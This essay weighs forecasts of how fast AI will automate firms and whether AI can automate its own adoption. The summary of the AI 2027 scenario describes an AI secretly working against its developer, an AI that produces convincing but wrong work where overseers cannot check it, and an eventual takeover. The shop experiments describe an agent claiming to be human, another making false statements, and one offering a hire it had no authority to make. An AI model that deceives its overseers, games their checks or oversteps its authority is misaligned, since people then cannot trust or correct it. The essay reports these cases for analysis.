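There is little evidence for the estimate of how much progress smarter researchers could make with the same computing power. Alexander says the group asked AI researchers how much faster they would work with many AI helpers and no extra computing power, and most said somewhat faster. The forecast of about a year from automated coding to superintelligence assumes that many such modest gains compound. The group thought the events of 2027 could plausibly happen up to five times more slowly or more quickly. At the slow end, firms and governments would have about five years to react instead of one.

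### An AI worker that firms can hire

In AI 2027, OpenBrain keeps its best systems to itself until July 2027, when rivals come close to matching the automated coder it had in January. It then releases Agent-3-mini, which costs a tenth as much as Agent-3 and is still better than a typical OpenBrain employee. Companies almost stop hiring programmers, and investors put billions into start-ups that promise to disrupt white-collar professions. Consultants who integrate AI into existing businesses have more work than ever, so even in this scenario people do much of the integration at first.

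An AI that behaves like an employee may be easier to adopt than ordinary software. Firms had to adapt to steam and electricity, and owners who wanted the full benefit of electric motors often had to build a new factory. But a firm that hires remote workers already has a way to give them system accounts, managers and instructions. If AI can take instructions through the same workplace chat and ask a colleague when it is unsure, it can fit into the firm's existing workflow.

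Such a worker would also work many more hours. A person works about 40 of the 168 hours in a week, while an AI running nonstop at 30 times human speed, as Agent-3 does, would do about 126 weeks of human work every week. An ordinary company would waste much of that speed, because the AI would spend most of its time waiting for somebody to reply. Firms with the fewest people involved in the AI's work would benefit first.

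It therefore matters whether an existing organisation adopts AI or someone builds a new organisation out of AI workers. Both involve AI doing jobs that people do now, but most of the delays that Narayanan and Kapoor describe, such as retraining staff, redesigning workflows and winning over managers, occur in existing organisations. A new firm staffed by AI would have no established habits to change.

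### Firms made of AI workers

The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel developed this idea in a January 2025 essay on fully automated companies, quoted at length in Marginal Revolution's *The wisdom of Dwarkesh* (2025). Patel thought most people pictured a future in which everybody has a very clever assistant who never sleeps. In his view, that picture leaves out the advantages AI workers would have as a group because they are digital. People can copy them, merge them, run more of them and improve them by selection, at a speed no human workforce could match.

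For example, an insurance company's best claims handler might have twenty years of experience, but the company has only one of her and must train somebody else when she retires. If an AI reached the same standard, the company could run a thousand copies the morning after a hurricane and shut most of them down a month later. Patel's point about copying tacit knowledge also applies, since each copy would know everything the original AI had learned on the job.

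Learning could spread in the same way. If one copy found that a certain garage inflates its repair bills, the company could add this to a memory that all the copies share. In a human firm, a handler who noticed the same thing might mention it only to a few colleagues. In the scenario, 400,000 copies of Agent-5, OpenBrain's system of late 2027, use a shared memory of this kind.

Coordination may be the largest difference. Ten people can form 45 pairs who might need to talk, and a thousand people can form 499,500. Human firms cope by dividing into departments with managers, but information gets lost as it passes between levels. AI workers could in principle all read the same complete record of the company's business. They would also have no careers to protect, unless training gave them goals of their own. An owner could copy an entire successful company, including its managers, whereas a human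 company that opens a second office often struggles to reproduce what made the first one good.

The same features create risks that human firms don't have. A thousand copies of one claims handler share her blind spots, so a mistake that one person would make a few times could affect every claim on the same day. Reading the whole company record also uses computing power each time, so firms might still need managers and summaries in some form. Nobody has yet run a large firm like this, and the argument for its advantages is based on reasoning about what digital workers could do.

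In June 2027, OpenBrain contains a "corporation of AIs" with its own divisions and managers. Research would slow by half without the company's human researchers, who work late into the night to keep up. By September, the human staff deal with the AIs much as a board of directors deals with a company. Executives hand over strategic decisions only gradually, as Agent-3 builds a record of good short-term advice.

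A slower scenario, *Looking back from 2041*, has companies with no human workers appearing in 2032, mostly as gimmicks. Their human boards have to act as managers, and the companies don't do very well. Over the following years, automated management spreads instead. Many firms end up with a human board, hardly any human managers, and human employees doing the tasks that suit people best, until cheap general-purpose robots arrive in the late 2030s. Junior staff would therefore keep their jobs longer than their managers, the opposite of what people usually expect for office work.

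A firm of AI workers would still depend on human institutions. It would need a bank account, customers and someone who can be held legally liable, and in law or medicine it would need licences. Building a firm from scratch removes its internal delays, but it would not speed up the courts, regulators and clients the firm deals with.

### Why would slow institutions follow?

Kokotajlo and his co-authors expect competition to push slow institutions to move faster. In their scenario, the US Department of Defense wants OpenBrain's systems in late 2026, but its procurement process delays them. Then, in February 2027, officials see that Agent-2 can run thousands of hacking attempts at once, and AI rises from fifth to second on the administration's list of priorities. Chinese spies steal Agent-2 the same month. When OpenBrain's American rivals ask for rules to slow OpenBrain down, the President sides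 with OpenBrain.

In the scenario *AI 2027*, a memo leaked in October 2027 contains evidence that OpenBrain's AI, Agent-4, is secretly working against the company, and the government sets up a joint committee to oversee OpenBrain. The scenario has two endings. In one, the committee votes 6–4 to keep using Agent-4, largely because the Chinese company DeepCent is only two months behind. By December, members of Congress and cabinet officials are talking to Agent-4's successor for hours a day, and in 2030 the AI kills almost everyone. In the other ending, the committee chooses to slow down, and people remain in control.

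In the 6–4 ending, the officials know the danger but carry on because they think a rival won't stop. The authors assume the same pressure would affect economic policy. Alexander argues that once one country had superintelligent AI, adopting it fully rather than half-heartedly might mean growing by 50% a year instead of 25%. If two equal economies grew at those rates, the faster one would be about two and a half times as large as the other after five years. He thinks no government would accept such a gap in growth with China for more than a year or so.

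Alexander thinks investors would almost certainly buy a share in a superintelligence, and that an AI company could buy its factories. In 2025, OpenAI was already worth more than all the American car companies except Tesla combined. As a precedent, he cites Willow Run, a bomber plant that Ford built for the American government during the Second World War. Three years after the government asked for it, the plant was finishing a bomber every hour.

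The scenario shortens the three years to one, on the grounds that a superintelligence would do better than the officials of the 1940s. Alexander, who helped write the scenario, says he is sceptical of this step. Willow Run also had a single product and a single customer, who would take every bomber it could make. It shows how fast a government at war can build a factory, but it is weak evidence of how fast thousands of firms with different customers can change.

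In the AI 2027 scenario, America and China both set up special economic zones in 2028, where AI plans production and the usual regulations don't apply. Agent-5 directs human builders through phones and smart glasses, and by the end of the year the zones produce a million robots a month. Most of the factories make more factories, so the robot economy doubles in about a year, while today's economy takes about twenty. AI 2027 bases the one-year figure partly on the observation that a modern car plant produces its own weight in cars in less than a year. The comparison is loose because a car plant relies on thousands of suppliers and can't make its own machine tools or chips. AI 2027 acknowledges that all of this is hard to predict.

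### Who expects what, and when?

Published forecasts refer to different events, so their dates can be compared only alongside their definitions. The figures for Kokotajlo and Lifland come from the AI Futures Project's *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027* and *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), and from the latest revision, *Q3.5 Timelines Update* by Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026). Kokotajlo founded the AI Futures Project to produce the scenario.

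| Forecaster | Forecast made | Event | Expected date |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kokotajlo | April 2025 | AI at least as good as top experts at virtually all cognitive tasks | 2028 (median) |
| Lifland | April 2025 | The same | 2031 (median) |
| Kokotajlo | November 2025 | The same | 2030 (median) |
| Lifland | November 2025 | The same | 2035 (median) |
| Kokotajlo | April 2026 | An AI company would rather lay off all its software engineers than stop using AI to write software | Mid-2028 (median) |
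| Lifland | April 2026 | The same | Mid-2030 (median) |
| Kokotajlo, Lifland and colleagues | November 2026 | An AI company would rather rely on automated researchers alone than on the world's best human researchers without AI | Probably 2027 |
| Alexander | June 2026 | AI clever enough to do 90% of knowledge-work jobs | 2034 (median) |
| Patel | November 2026 | AI matches the best experts in every field | By 2030 |
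| Erdil | November 2026 | Full automation | 2040 (median) |

The *AI 2027* group moved its forecast dates later during 2025, then earlier during 2026, as coding agents improved faster than it had expected. The November 2026 revision followed an estimate by METR that Anthropic was making progress about twice as fast as it used to, mostly thanks to AI. According to *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (Lifland and Kokotajlo, 2026), events had moved at about three quarters of the scenario's speed by July 2026. Since August the group's forecasts have assumed that AI develops as fast as is technically feasible, so they leave out any pause that governments might impose.

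A simple model that the AI Futures Project published in August 2026 shows where such dates come from. In the model, AI makes programmers *u* times as fast, and the gain, *u* − 1, doubles at regular intervals. Kokotajlo's best guesses were that *u* was 2 at the time, that the gain doubled every five months, and that AI would have fully automated coding when *u* reached 20. The gain then has to grow from 1 to 19, which takes log₂ 19 ≈ 4.2 doublings, or 21 months, so coding would be fully automated in the spring of 2028.

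If AI was making programmers only 4% faster, the lowest figure Kokotajlo considered plausible, the gain would need 8.9 doublings, or 44 months, and the forecast date would move to the spring of 2030. Even a large error about the current speed-up would therefore shift the forecast by only two years. The doubling time matters more, because if it were ten months the original wait would double. Kokotajlo's evidence for the doubling time includes two surveys of Anthropic employees, who put the speed-up at 1.25 times in September 2025 and 4 times in April 2026. The earlier figure is a median among heavy users and the later one a geometric mean, and the group thinks employees probably overestimate their gains.

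*My AI Opinions* (Alexander, 2026) estimates the arrival of AGI separately from its effect on jobs. Alexander gives AGI a 25% chance of arriving by 2027, 50% by 2034 and 75% by 2045. He defines a "diffusion gap" as the time between AI being able to do 90% of knowledge-work jobs and AI actually doing half of them. He thinks there is a 25% chance that the gap is under three years and a 50% chance that it is under ten. If the two estimates are independent, there is only about a 6% chance that AGI arrives by 2027 and AI does half of knowledge work within three years after that. Alexander therefore expects a good deal of delay between AGI and its effect on jobs, even though he co-wrote the fast scenario.

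Readers of Astral Codex Ten, Alexander's blog, debated what his definition implies for employment. One pointed out that the remaining 10% of the work probably includes steps that everything else depends on. Those steps would become more valuable, and firms might hire more people to do them. Under the bottleneck formula, if AI does 90% of a profession's work instantly, output rises at most tenfold, because it is limited by how fast people do the last tenth.

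Patel has moved towards the rapid automation view. In July 2025 he gave AGI a 60% chance of arriving by 2040, according to the summary of his Limitless Podcast interview. In November 2026 he wrote in *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development* that he expected AI to match the best human AI researchers within a couple of years. A major reason was the speed of AI's progress in mathematics. Earlier that year he would have said that superintelligence was at least the better part of a decade away.

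The researcher Ege Erdil still expects a longer wait, though the gap has narrowed. In 2025 he appeared with Tamay Besiroglu in an interview titled *AGI is Still 30 Years Away*. By November 2026, when he debated Kokotajlo in *AI researchers debate what we should do next* (Patel, 2026), his median forecast for full automation was 2040. He gave about a 20% chance that an explosion of AI progress would produce systems more competent than any human expert before 2029, while Kokotajlo gave more than 50%. Both thought a serious plan was needed even at the lower probability.

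Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, is often counted among the forecasters who expect the fastest change, though his best-known prediction is about science. In the essay *Machines of Loving Grace* (2024), he argued that AI could deliver 50 to 100 years of progress in biology in five to ten years, which he called a "compressed 21st century". This tenfold speed-up is much smaller than the one *AI 2027* expects from superintelligence, because Amodei thought experiments, missing data and human institutions would hold back even very capable AI. Anthropic also predicted that AI as powerful as Amodei described would arrive by early 2027. *What's up with Anthropic predicting AGI by early 2027?*, an essay from Redwood Research, a nonprofit that studies how to keep AI under control, found it unclear how likely the company thought this was. The essay expected the prediction to be clearly disproved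 by the middle of 2027.

### Does a lead in coding carry over to other work?

The path to transforming organisations starts with coding, where AI is unusually strong because a computer can check whether a program works. Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks* predicted that by the end of 2026 AI would have an even chance of completing software tasks that take a person years, provided the result was easy to check and the task needed few new ideas. At 90% reliability, it expected the limit to be tasks that take hours or days. Most office work is harder to check than software. When Epoch AI gave leading models its own office work, it would have rejected or sent back every result.

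In the scenario by Kokotajlo and his co-authors, AI training extends to many more kinds of work in the spring of 2027. The fictional company OpenBrain lets a model think for longer, or runs many copies on one problem, and keeps the best result. It then trains a new model to reach that result quickly, and repeats the process with the new model. This method had worked mainly for mathematics and code, where it is easier to tell which result is best. Now models can judge things like the quality of a report well enough for the method to work on many other tasks. OpenBrain's automated coders also build training exercises for skills that its model Agent-3 lacks, such as choosing good research questions and coordinating large teams.

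Training exercises are easier to create than to score. Automated coders could write a realistic simulation of a company merger in an afternoon, but nobody can say for years whether a merger was a good idea. AI 2027 describes a version of this problem. In its scenario, Agent-3 becomes honest where researchers can check its answers, but elsewhere it learns to produce work that looks good to them. A firm using such an agent might get excellent code but persuasive, mistaken strategy papers.

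However, the chain only needs the lead in coding to carry over to AI research, which is much closer to coding than law or management are. The better AI that results might then learn those fields too. Some early support for this comes from preliminary tests by a group called P-Zero Research, in which Claude Opus 5 matched human experts at judging research ideas, though only on tasks with answers that someone could check.

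### Sectors sheltered from competition

Competition changes an industry quickly when customers can easily leave. A software company whose rival builds the same product with AI at a tenth of the price has months to respond. A state school doesn't lose its pupils to a better-automated school, because most children go to a school nearby. Hospital patients go where their insurer and doctor send them, and a licensing office has no rival.

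Three of Alexander's readers described the difference at their own workplaces. One, who leads a technical team, said that senior engineers at the company no longer wrote code by hand, and that some jobs which used to take a week now took an hour of planning and two hours of supervised AI work. Another, at a state agency, said that nothing had changed in 18 months and that things might soon get worse because the agency couldn't keep its software up to date. A third, in a job close to the public sector, couldn't use ordinary chatbots at work and had saved half an hour the day before by using a personal laptop at home. These are only three self-selected blog commenters, but their employers differ in how much competition they face, which one would expect to matter.

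The scenario allows for some of this. In its version of 2028, new medicines appear every week and still pass through the Food and Drug Administration at an "excruciatingly slow" speed, although faster than ever before. Rivalry with China pushes the American government to hurry its army and its AI companies, but gives it little reason to hurry primary schools. The scenario largely goes round the slow sectors by using special economic zones, which can double in size each year while the hospitals outside them work much as they did before. An economy could then grow explosively even though most existing organisations had barely changed.

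Kokotajlo's group expects AI to take over the sheltered sectors eventually. Its 2026 proposal, *AI 2040: Plan A*, describes a deliberate slowdown in which America and China agree to delay superintelligence until 2040. Even with this slowdown, the economy roughly doubles every year and only 8% of Americans have paid work by the mid-2030s, according to *AI 2027's author returns with a plan to change the ending*. Nurses, teachers and officials make up far more than 8% of workers, so most of their jobs would have to disappear within about ten years.

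Erdil and Besiroglu's interview gives a reason to doubt that timetable. They compare AI to the extra horsepower of the Industrial Revolution, which mattered but was only one of many changes at the time. Farming, transport, law and finance also changed, and people moved to the cities. If AI's effects depend on a similar set of changes, sectors that face little competition could hold back those that competition transforms. Forecasts of job losses also depend on the price of the models, which is uncertain (Carnegie Endowment, 2026). An AI worker as good as an employee will replace few people in a school or a clinic until it is also clearly cheaper and someone with the authority to make the change wants to make it.

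## Can AI automate its own adoption?

The forecast that AI will take decades to change organisations is based on the assumption that people will do most of the reorganising. If AI agents could do this work, they would get better at it as models improved, and the delay would shrink. The dispute depends more on whether agents can do this work than on any other question. The two camps could agree exactly on what AI will be able to do in 2030 and still disagree about whether a typical bank would be using it by 2032.

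### The work of adopting AI

Suppose a regional bank wants AI agents to process small-business loan applications, which its loan officers now handle with software from the 1990s. The bank has to complete the tasks below before the agents can take over.

| Task | What an agent could do | What the bank would still need |
|---|---|---|
| Finding uses | Read logs and manuals, and suggest where AI would help | Managers who agree on the priorities |
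| Connecting data and old software | Write the connecting code, or work the old software through its screens | Permission to open customers' records |
| Learning unwritten practice | Watch cases, question staff and keep notes | Staff who are willing to explain |
| Testing | Replay thousands of past applications | Time for new loans to be repaid or not |
| Getting approval | Draft the evidence and answer questions | A decision by someone legally responsible |
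| Retraining staff | Write courses and coach each person | Hours of practice by the staff |
| Redesigning roles and authority | Propose new jobs and reporting lines | Consent from managers and staff, and the legal right to change contracts |

Most of the middle column is cognitive work, some of which agents already do. The last column consists of consent, legal authority and elapsed time, which a smarter agent doesn't automatically provide.

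Testing can involve both. The agents could replay ten years of applications overnight, but the records show repayments only for businesses that got a loan, so nobody knows how the rejected ones would have done. To learn whether the agents judge such businesses well, the bank has to lend to some of them and wait to see whether they repay, and a faster model doesn't shorten that wait.

An AI agent also needs workers' cooperation to learn their tacit knowledge. An experienced loan officer may know that a garden centre's accounts always look bad in January. She could tell the agent, but she has little reason to if it is going to replace her. The blogger theahura (2026), in *AI is not a normal technology*, suggests paying people to let a company record them at work, then training the next model on the recordings. That might secure her cooperation, but the bank would also have to agree to recordings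 that contain its customers' financial information.

In *Agentic AI as a Social Phenomenon*, Bryan (2025), an economist at the University of Toronto, ranks the difficulties of deploying an AI agent. The easiest are the two technical problems, explaining the task and making sure the agent tries to do it. Predicting how the agent will fare with people and other agents is harder, and getting them to give it information and help is harder still. The hardest is getting partners, customers and regulators to permit what it does. Even with the two technical problems solved, Bryan expects the benefits to lag behind the technology, perhaps by many years.

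Bryan's ranking also helps explain why chatbots spread so quickly. A worker can try a chatbot alone, but an agent that negotiates purchases or monitors staff affects contracts, careers and rules that other people control.

### A 24-month project

As an illustration, suppose the bank's project would take 24 months without help from AI. Finding uses, connecting the software and testing take the first 14 months, approval then takes 4, and retraining and redesign take the last 6. The table shows what happens if AI does the first 14 months of work ten times as fast, with various kinds of help on the rest.

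| What changes | First part | Approval | Retraining and redesign | Total months | Times as fast |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No help from AI | 14 | 4 | 6 | 24 | 1 |
| AI does the first part ten times as fast | 1.4 | 4 | 6 | 11.4 | 2.1 |
| Retraining and redesign also take half as long | 1.4 | 4 | 3 | 8.4 | 2.9 |
| A new firm has nothing to redesign | 1.4 | 4 | 0 | 5.4 | 4.4 |
| The existing bank's AI also drafts the approval files | 1.4 | 2.2 | 6 | 9.6 | 2.5 |
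| The new firm's AI also drafts the approval files | 1.4 | 2.2 | 0 | 3.6 | 6.7 |

A tenfold speed-up of the first part makes the whole project only about twice as fast. A hundredfold speed-up would hardly improve on that, since the project would still take 10.1 months. These figures assume that approval and reorganisation take as long as they did before. How much people expect better models to shorten the project further therefore depends on whether they accept that assumption.

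The difference matters a great deal across an economy. Factories took about forty years to reorganise around the electric motor. If AI halved a delay of that length, organisations would still need two decades, compared with about nine years if it cut the delay by the new firm's factor of 4.4.

Some of the new firm's advantage comes from being new, as it did for start-ups in earlier decades. The firm had no existing jobs to redesign, so it would have needed only 18 months even without AI. AI makes it 3.3 times as fast as that.

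The tenfold figure may also be too generous. Some of the first 14 months would be spent waiting for the IT department to grant access or for test loans to mature. If that waiting took three months, the first part would take 4.1 months and the whole project 14.1, only 1.7 times as fast as without AI. But managers could also overlap the stages. If they retrained staff while waiting for approval, the project would take 7.4 months at the full tenfold speedup, though they would risk training people for a system that the regulator then rejects.

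Approval is the least predictable part. The table assumes that its four months are split equally between preparing documents, which AI does ten times as fast, and waiting for a decision. If AI also argued the case for approval so well that the approvers decided in one month instead of two, the existing bank would finish in 8.6 months and the new firm in 2.6.

In *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology*, Narayanan and Kapoor predict that AI will not meaningfully outperform trained people at persuading others to act against their own interests. An official who would be blamed if a tool failed has an interest in refusing it, so AI may be no better than a trained person at talking them into approval. However, approving a tool that works isn't against the official's interests, so AI could still win approvals faster by producing better evidence.

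AI can also slow approval by helping firms apply faster. If a regulator can decide on ten applications a month and AI lets firms submit twenty, the backlog grows by ten a month, and after a year a new applicant faces a twelve-month wait. The regulator could use AI to read the applications, but then it would have to adopt AI itself, which would need its own approvals and retraining.

### The case that general AI needs little help

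*The real AI deploys itself*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, lists four obstacles to adopting AI. AI might need to learn from real-world experience, firms have to work out how to fit it into their workflows, leaders are slow to trust it, and regulation and other social factors get in the way. The essay accepts that all four will matter for the foreseeable future, but argues that skilled people can already reduce them a good deal and that the real problem is a shortage of such people. A sufficiently capable AI would end the shortage by doing the work of any number of scientists, consultants, salespeople and lobbyists, and copies of it would share what they learned.

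Generality should also reduce integration work. Ordinary business software can't exchange data with a bank's old loan system until programmers build a connection. An agent that can read a screen and use a keyboard could work the old system the way loan officers do, and the bank would only have to give it an account. The agent might be slower, but it could start next week and build a better connection later.

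theahura extends the argument to jobs that don't exist yet. Suppose that AI can do everything better than people, and that any job AI does better will go to AI. If AI creates new jobs, such as managing AI systems, those will go to AI as well, and so will any jobs that they create. theahura concludes that the only real disagreement left is whether AI can come to do everything a person can.

The argument is valid, but its second premise, "If AI does a job better, it will end up doing that job", assumes that organisations will adopt AI and leaves open whether this takes one year or forty. Some jobs also involve being held responsible for decisions. A bank's chief risk officer can be dismissed or fined for a bad decision, which is part of why regulators accept the officer's signature. Even if an AI made better decisions, it could not take over that role until the law changed.

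The claim that adoption is slow because skilled labour is scarce is easier to check against history. If it is true, organisations with plenty of money should be able to hire skilled people and adopt new technology quickly. Governments could have paid for enough engineers to modernise air traffic control, but they still haven't done it. The claim is much more plausible for medium-sized companies that can't afford consultants.

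### The case that the limits lie elsewhere

Narayanan and Kapoor reply that the binding limits are outside the AI system. Bryan's account of the tractor shows how many such limits there can be. A farmer in 1885 could have foreseen driving to market in a car. The larger gain came from tractors, but first somebody had to invent suitable ploughs and adjustable wheels, and dealers had to sell them locally. Farms had to grow large enough to justify the cost. They also needed silos for the extra grain, railway spurs to move it, and mechanics instead of men with scythes. Thirty years later, most farmers would still have lacked many of these benefits.

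A capable AI could have designed the plough and the wheels quickly, but it could not have made neighbouring farmers sell their land. The tractor's history therefore gives a little support to both sides, since some of the thirty years went on invention and some on bargaining between people who wanted different things.

The same mixture appears inside a modern company. In Bryan's example, a car manufacturer uses an agent to buy parts. The agent needs to know how much a new part would speed up production, but workers may hide the answer to avoid being given higher targets. Managers whose careers depend on which part the company buys will try to influence the choice. If the agent then negotiates a 20,000-page contract covering every contingency, someone has to sign it, and it is unclear whether that person should be liable for a document nobody can read.

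Bryan advises loosening the rules early. For example, a company whose agents write cheap software for a single project should stop reviewing each program as if it were a major purchase from a supplier. New laws could link each agent to an owner. Bryan compares this with the rise of large corporations, which also required new careers and legal institutions that society then created. Kapoor and colleagues likewise treat bans on AI legal advice and resistance to self-driving cars as obstacles that people can change.

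The lobbyists in the LessWrong essay might get this done sooner, but trade unions, professional bodies and rival firms could hire the same lobbyists. *The real AI deploys itself* acknowledges that people can add friction as well as remove it, for example when a nonprofit exposes a company for breaking the rules. It expects AI companies to win anyway because they get their own technology first. This argument is stronger if AI improves so fast that a lead of a few months is decisive, and weaker if rivals and campaigners soon have systems nearly as good.

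In a joint statement for Asterisk, both camps agreed that current AI should not have autonomous control over critical systems, including technology companies and government decision-making. Kokotajlo, Lifland and Larsen think it may make sense to hand over important decisions later, once someone has rigorously shown that the systems are safe. If firms and governments follow this advice, the 24-month project will still include the wait for human approval until that proof exists.

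### Engineers whom AI companies send to customers

AI companies have been hiring many people, usually called forward deployed engineers, to help customers adopt their products. *What are Forward Deployed Engineers, and why are they so in demand?* (Orosz, 2025) describes them as software engineers who alternate between working inside a customer's team and working on their own company's product. The role comes from the data analysis company Palantir, which employed more of these engineers than ordinary software engineers until 2016.

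In May 2026, OpenAI launched a separate business to help organisations adopt AI, the OpenAI Deployment Company, with more than $4 billion of initial investment. It also agreed to buy Tomoro, a consulting firm with about 150 engineers and deployment specialists (OpenAI, 2026). Two months later, Axios reported that a second purchase, of Northslope, would bring the number of engineers into the hundreds (*OpenAI deployment arm to acquire Northslope*, 2026). The deal still needed regulators' approval (Dina, *OpenAI buys Northslope to sell AI adoption, not models*, 2026). Amazon's cloud business, AWS, announced $1 billion for a similar organisation that would place thousands of engineers with customers (TechRadar, *Who really needs Forward Deployed Engineers around AI?*).

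Job advertisements show the same growth. Skai's *Why forward deployed engineers are enterprise AI's newest fastest growing role* reports that postings on Indeed rose from 643 in April 2025 to 5,330 a year later. Nazarova (2026), in *Forward deployed engineers*, counts more than 7,300 American postings in the first nine months of 2026. Both figures come from software companies' blogs, and Nazarova's company sells this kind of help. The two figures can't be combined into one trend because they count different things.

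The work covers much of the first 14 months of the bank's project. OpenAI's engineers begin by studying where AI would be most valuable, then choose a few workflows with the customer's managers. They build and test systems inside the organisation, connecting the models to its data, tools and controls. They also help redesign the workflows, but the customer's leaders still have to agree to the changes.

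The Spanish bank BBVA provides an example close to the imaginary one. *全力推动企业部署AI*, Zhao Ying's Chinese summary of a Wall Street Journal report, describes how BBVA's staff had worked for months on an AI tool for analysing credit risk. An engineer from OpenAI then showed them a different design, in which some agents check the output of others, and the tool's accuracy rose from under 60% to 80%. BBVA is a founding partner of the Deployment Company, so it has reason to speak well of the arrangement. Still, the staff lacked know-how that a better model could have supplied. A person also needs to review the output of a tool that is 80% accurate, so the rest of the bank's process would change less than one might expect from the accuracy figure.

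According to Zhao, engagements last from a few months to several years, and each team usually has between one and five engineers. Forrester's *Forward-Deployed Engineers Are The Training Wheels For AI Reinvention* reports that AWS advertises a much faster pace, with an idea within 45 minutes, a prototype within 45 hours and an engagement with the customer within 45 days. This is a sales slogan, but it is plausible that ideas and prototypes come very quickly and that anything involving the customer takes longer.

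Google thinks agents can do part of the work of forward deployed engineers. The Information's *Google Says Its AI Can Do the Work of Forward Deployed Engineers* contrasts this with OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft and Amazon, which are spending billions of dollars to hire people. Constellation Research's *Forward deployed engineers* calls the hiring trend temporary, because agents should eventually become more like ordinary business software that customers can install without a go-between. *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* cites the work of OpenAI's engineers with John Deere, and directly with farmers, on advice about spraying pesticides as a sign that AI companies are having to help customers through the early difficulties of adoption.

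Another essay, *The more capable the agent, the more Forward Deployed Engineers you hire*, takes the opposite view to Constellation Research. It compares these engineers to the consultants who once fitted business software to each customer's complicated workflows. On this view, better agents can take on more complicated processes, and someone then has to fit them to each one.

The amount of human work per completed deployment is a better measure of whether AI is automating its own adoption than hiring figures, which can rise even as each project takes less work. Suppose AI companies carried out 100 projects last year at 12 engineer-months each, and this year they carry out 1,000 at three engineer-months each. They would need two and a half times as many engineers even though each project took a quarter of the work. If the human work per deployment falls quickly while results hold up, agents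 are automating adoption, however many engineers the companies are still hiring.

### What firms say is stopping them

Many organisations are trying agents, but fewer are scaling them up. ClickUp's *How Forward Deployed Engineers Drive AI Agent Adoption in 2026* quotes a McKinsey survey of business leaders in which 23% of organisations were scaling up agents and a further 39% were testing them. These figures depend on what each leader counts as an agent and as scaling.

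Forrester, a research firm, blames knowledge that agents can't reach. Most large companies have decades of business logic in spreadsheets, in how they handle exceptions, and in the heads of people who have worked there for 15 years or more. Forrester overstates the problem when it says agents can't read any of this, since an agent can read a spreadsheet if given access, and can often work out what the formulas are for. The knowledge in people's heads is harder to reach. The engineers whom AWS sends to customers address both by building a structured map of the customer's data and rules for the agents to use.

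Cost and doubt about the benefits also hold firms back. *Forward-deployed Engineers*, by the market research firm TBR, reports that even in coding, where adoption is most advanced, some customers have capped their AI spending, and some projects have stalled because nobody has shown that they pay for themselves. Better models might resolve the doubt about benefits, but whether they resolve the cost problem depends on their price.

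Customisation used to be a large part of the cost. Brookings' *The last mile problem in AI* studied computer vision, which lets software interpret images. It found that 80% of the vision tasks it examined could technically be automated, but far fewer were worth automating after counting the cost of adapting a system to each business. Supporters of rapid automation can find this encouraging, because if adaptation is what makes automation too expensive, an agent that adapts itself would remove the main obstacle in many small firms at once.

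### Agents that run a business

Experiments offer a more direct test than surveys. *TheAgentCompany* (2024) gives AI agents jobs in a simulated small software firm with its own project-management system, code store, chat service and shared files. The 175 tasks include programming, financial analysis and project management, and the agent has to question colleagues simulated by language models. Scripts check each task at several points and give partial credit. The researchers concluded that agents could speed up some work but were not close to automating everything, even though the tasks were well defined.

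That test used agents from 2024. A successor, *TheMCPCompany* (2025), reuses the simulated firm to measure how well agents handle a very large set of specialised tools. Neither benchmark tests adoption itself, because the researchers have already done that work by giving the agent working accounts, permission to see the files and colleagues willing to answer questions.

In a more realistic test, Anthropic let its Claude model run a small shop in its San Francisco office. The model chose stock, set prices and dealt with customers, who were Anthropic employees. Anthropic's *Project Vend* (2025) reports that in the first of two phases, the model, nicknamed Claudius, lost money. Employees talked it into selling tungsten cubes at a loss, and at one point it claimed to be a human in a blue blazer.

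For the second phase, Anthropic and its partner Andon Labs, a start-up that tests AI by giving it businesses to run, used newer versions of Claude. They added software for tracking customers, a web browser for checking suppliers' prices, and a display of what each item had cost. They also made a second agent chief executive, to set targets and approve financial decisions. Weeks with a negative profit margin largely disappeared, and the business expanded to New York and London.

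The AI chief executive deserved little of the credit. Discounts fell by about 80%, but refunds tripled and store credits doubled, so the shop was still giving money away. The chief executive granted requests for lenient treatment about eight times as often as it refused them. Anthropic suspected that it shared the shopkeeper's blind spots because both ran on the same model. This supports the worry that a firm made of copies of one model would repeat the same mistakes at every level.

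The most useful change was a set of procedures. The staff told Claudius to check prices and delivery times before answering a request, so its prices went up and its promises became realistic. Anthropic summarised this as "bureaucracy matters". The improvement came partly from better models, but people also did the redesign, one of the bank's seven tasks, by working out which procedures, tools and instructions the agent needed.

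Claudius also ran into laws it didn't know about. Claudius and the chief executive were ready to sign a contract to supply onions in January at a fixed price, until an employee told them about a 1958 US law that bans onion futures. Claudius also offered an employee a job as a security officer at $10 an hour, which was below California's minimum wage, and it had no authority to hire anyone. More knowledge would have prevented both mistakes, and newer models may well avoid them. But Anthropic had deliberately withheld the payment system so that a person would approve each purchase.

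Claudius's customers were colleagues having fun, but outsiders were harder on it. When Andon Labs installed a vending machine at the *Wall Street Journal*, reporters manipulated the agent into giving away its whole stock, according to Slashdot's *A Visit to San Francisco's AI-run Store* (2026).

Andon Labs then moved on to ordinary shops. In spring 2026 an agent called Luna opened a store in San Francisco with $100,000, a three-year lease and instructions to make a profit. KTVU's *New store managed by AI agents opens in San Francisco* reports that Luna advertised jobs and interviewed and hired staff, but made scheduling mistakes and placed large unnecessary orders. Luna forecast a profit within three months, but when a reporter visited in September, the shop had no customers and was losing money.

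Luna chose the two full-time employees, but Andon Labs is their legal employer and guarantees their pay (Fortune, 2026). *An AI store manager just fired its first human worker* (Stan, 2026) reports that in August Luna dismissed a worker who had been late for 17 of 23 shifts, after someone reminded it of the attendance policy it had written. *AI Store Manager Lies, Surveils Workers, and Makes Erroneous Decisions* (OECD, 2026), an entry in an international database of AI incidents, adds that Luna made false statements about the store and tried to hire someone in Afghanistan. The entry's summary is AI-generated, so it is weak evidence for the details.

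Andon Labs gave an agent named Mona, built on Google's Gemini, a budget of $21,000 to run a café in Stockholm. *Researchers Put Google Gemini in Charge of an Entire Coffee Shop* (Landymore, 2026) reports that Mona arranged electricity and internet, advertised for staff, opened accounts with wholesalers and obtained permits for outdoor seating. It handled these adoption tasks well, including a routine approval. But it then ordered 3,000 rubber gloves, bought tinned tomatoes that no dish on the menu used, and on some days failed to order bread in time. An Andon Labs employee thought that old orders had dropped out of the limited amount of text the model could consider at once.

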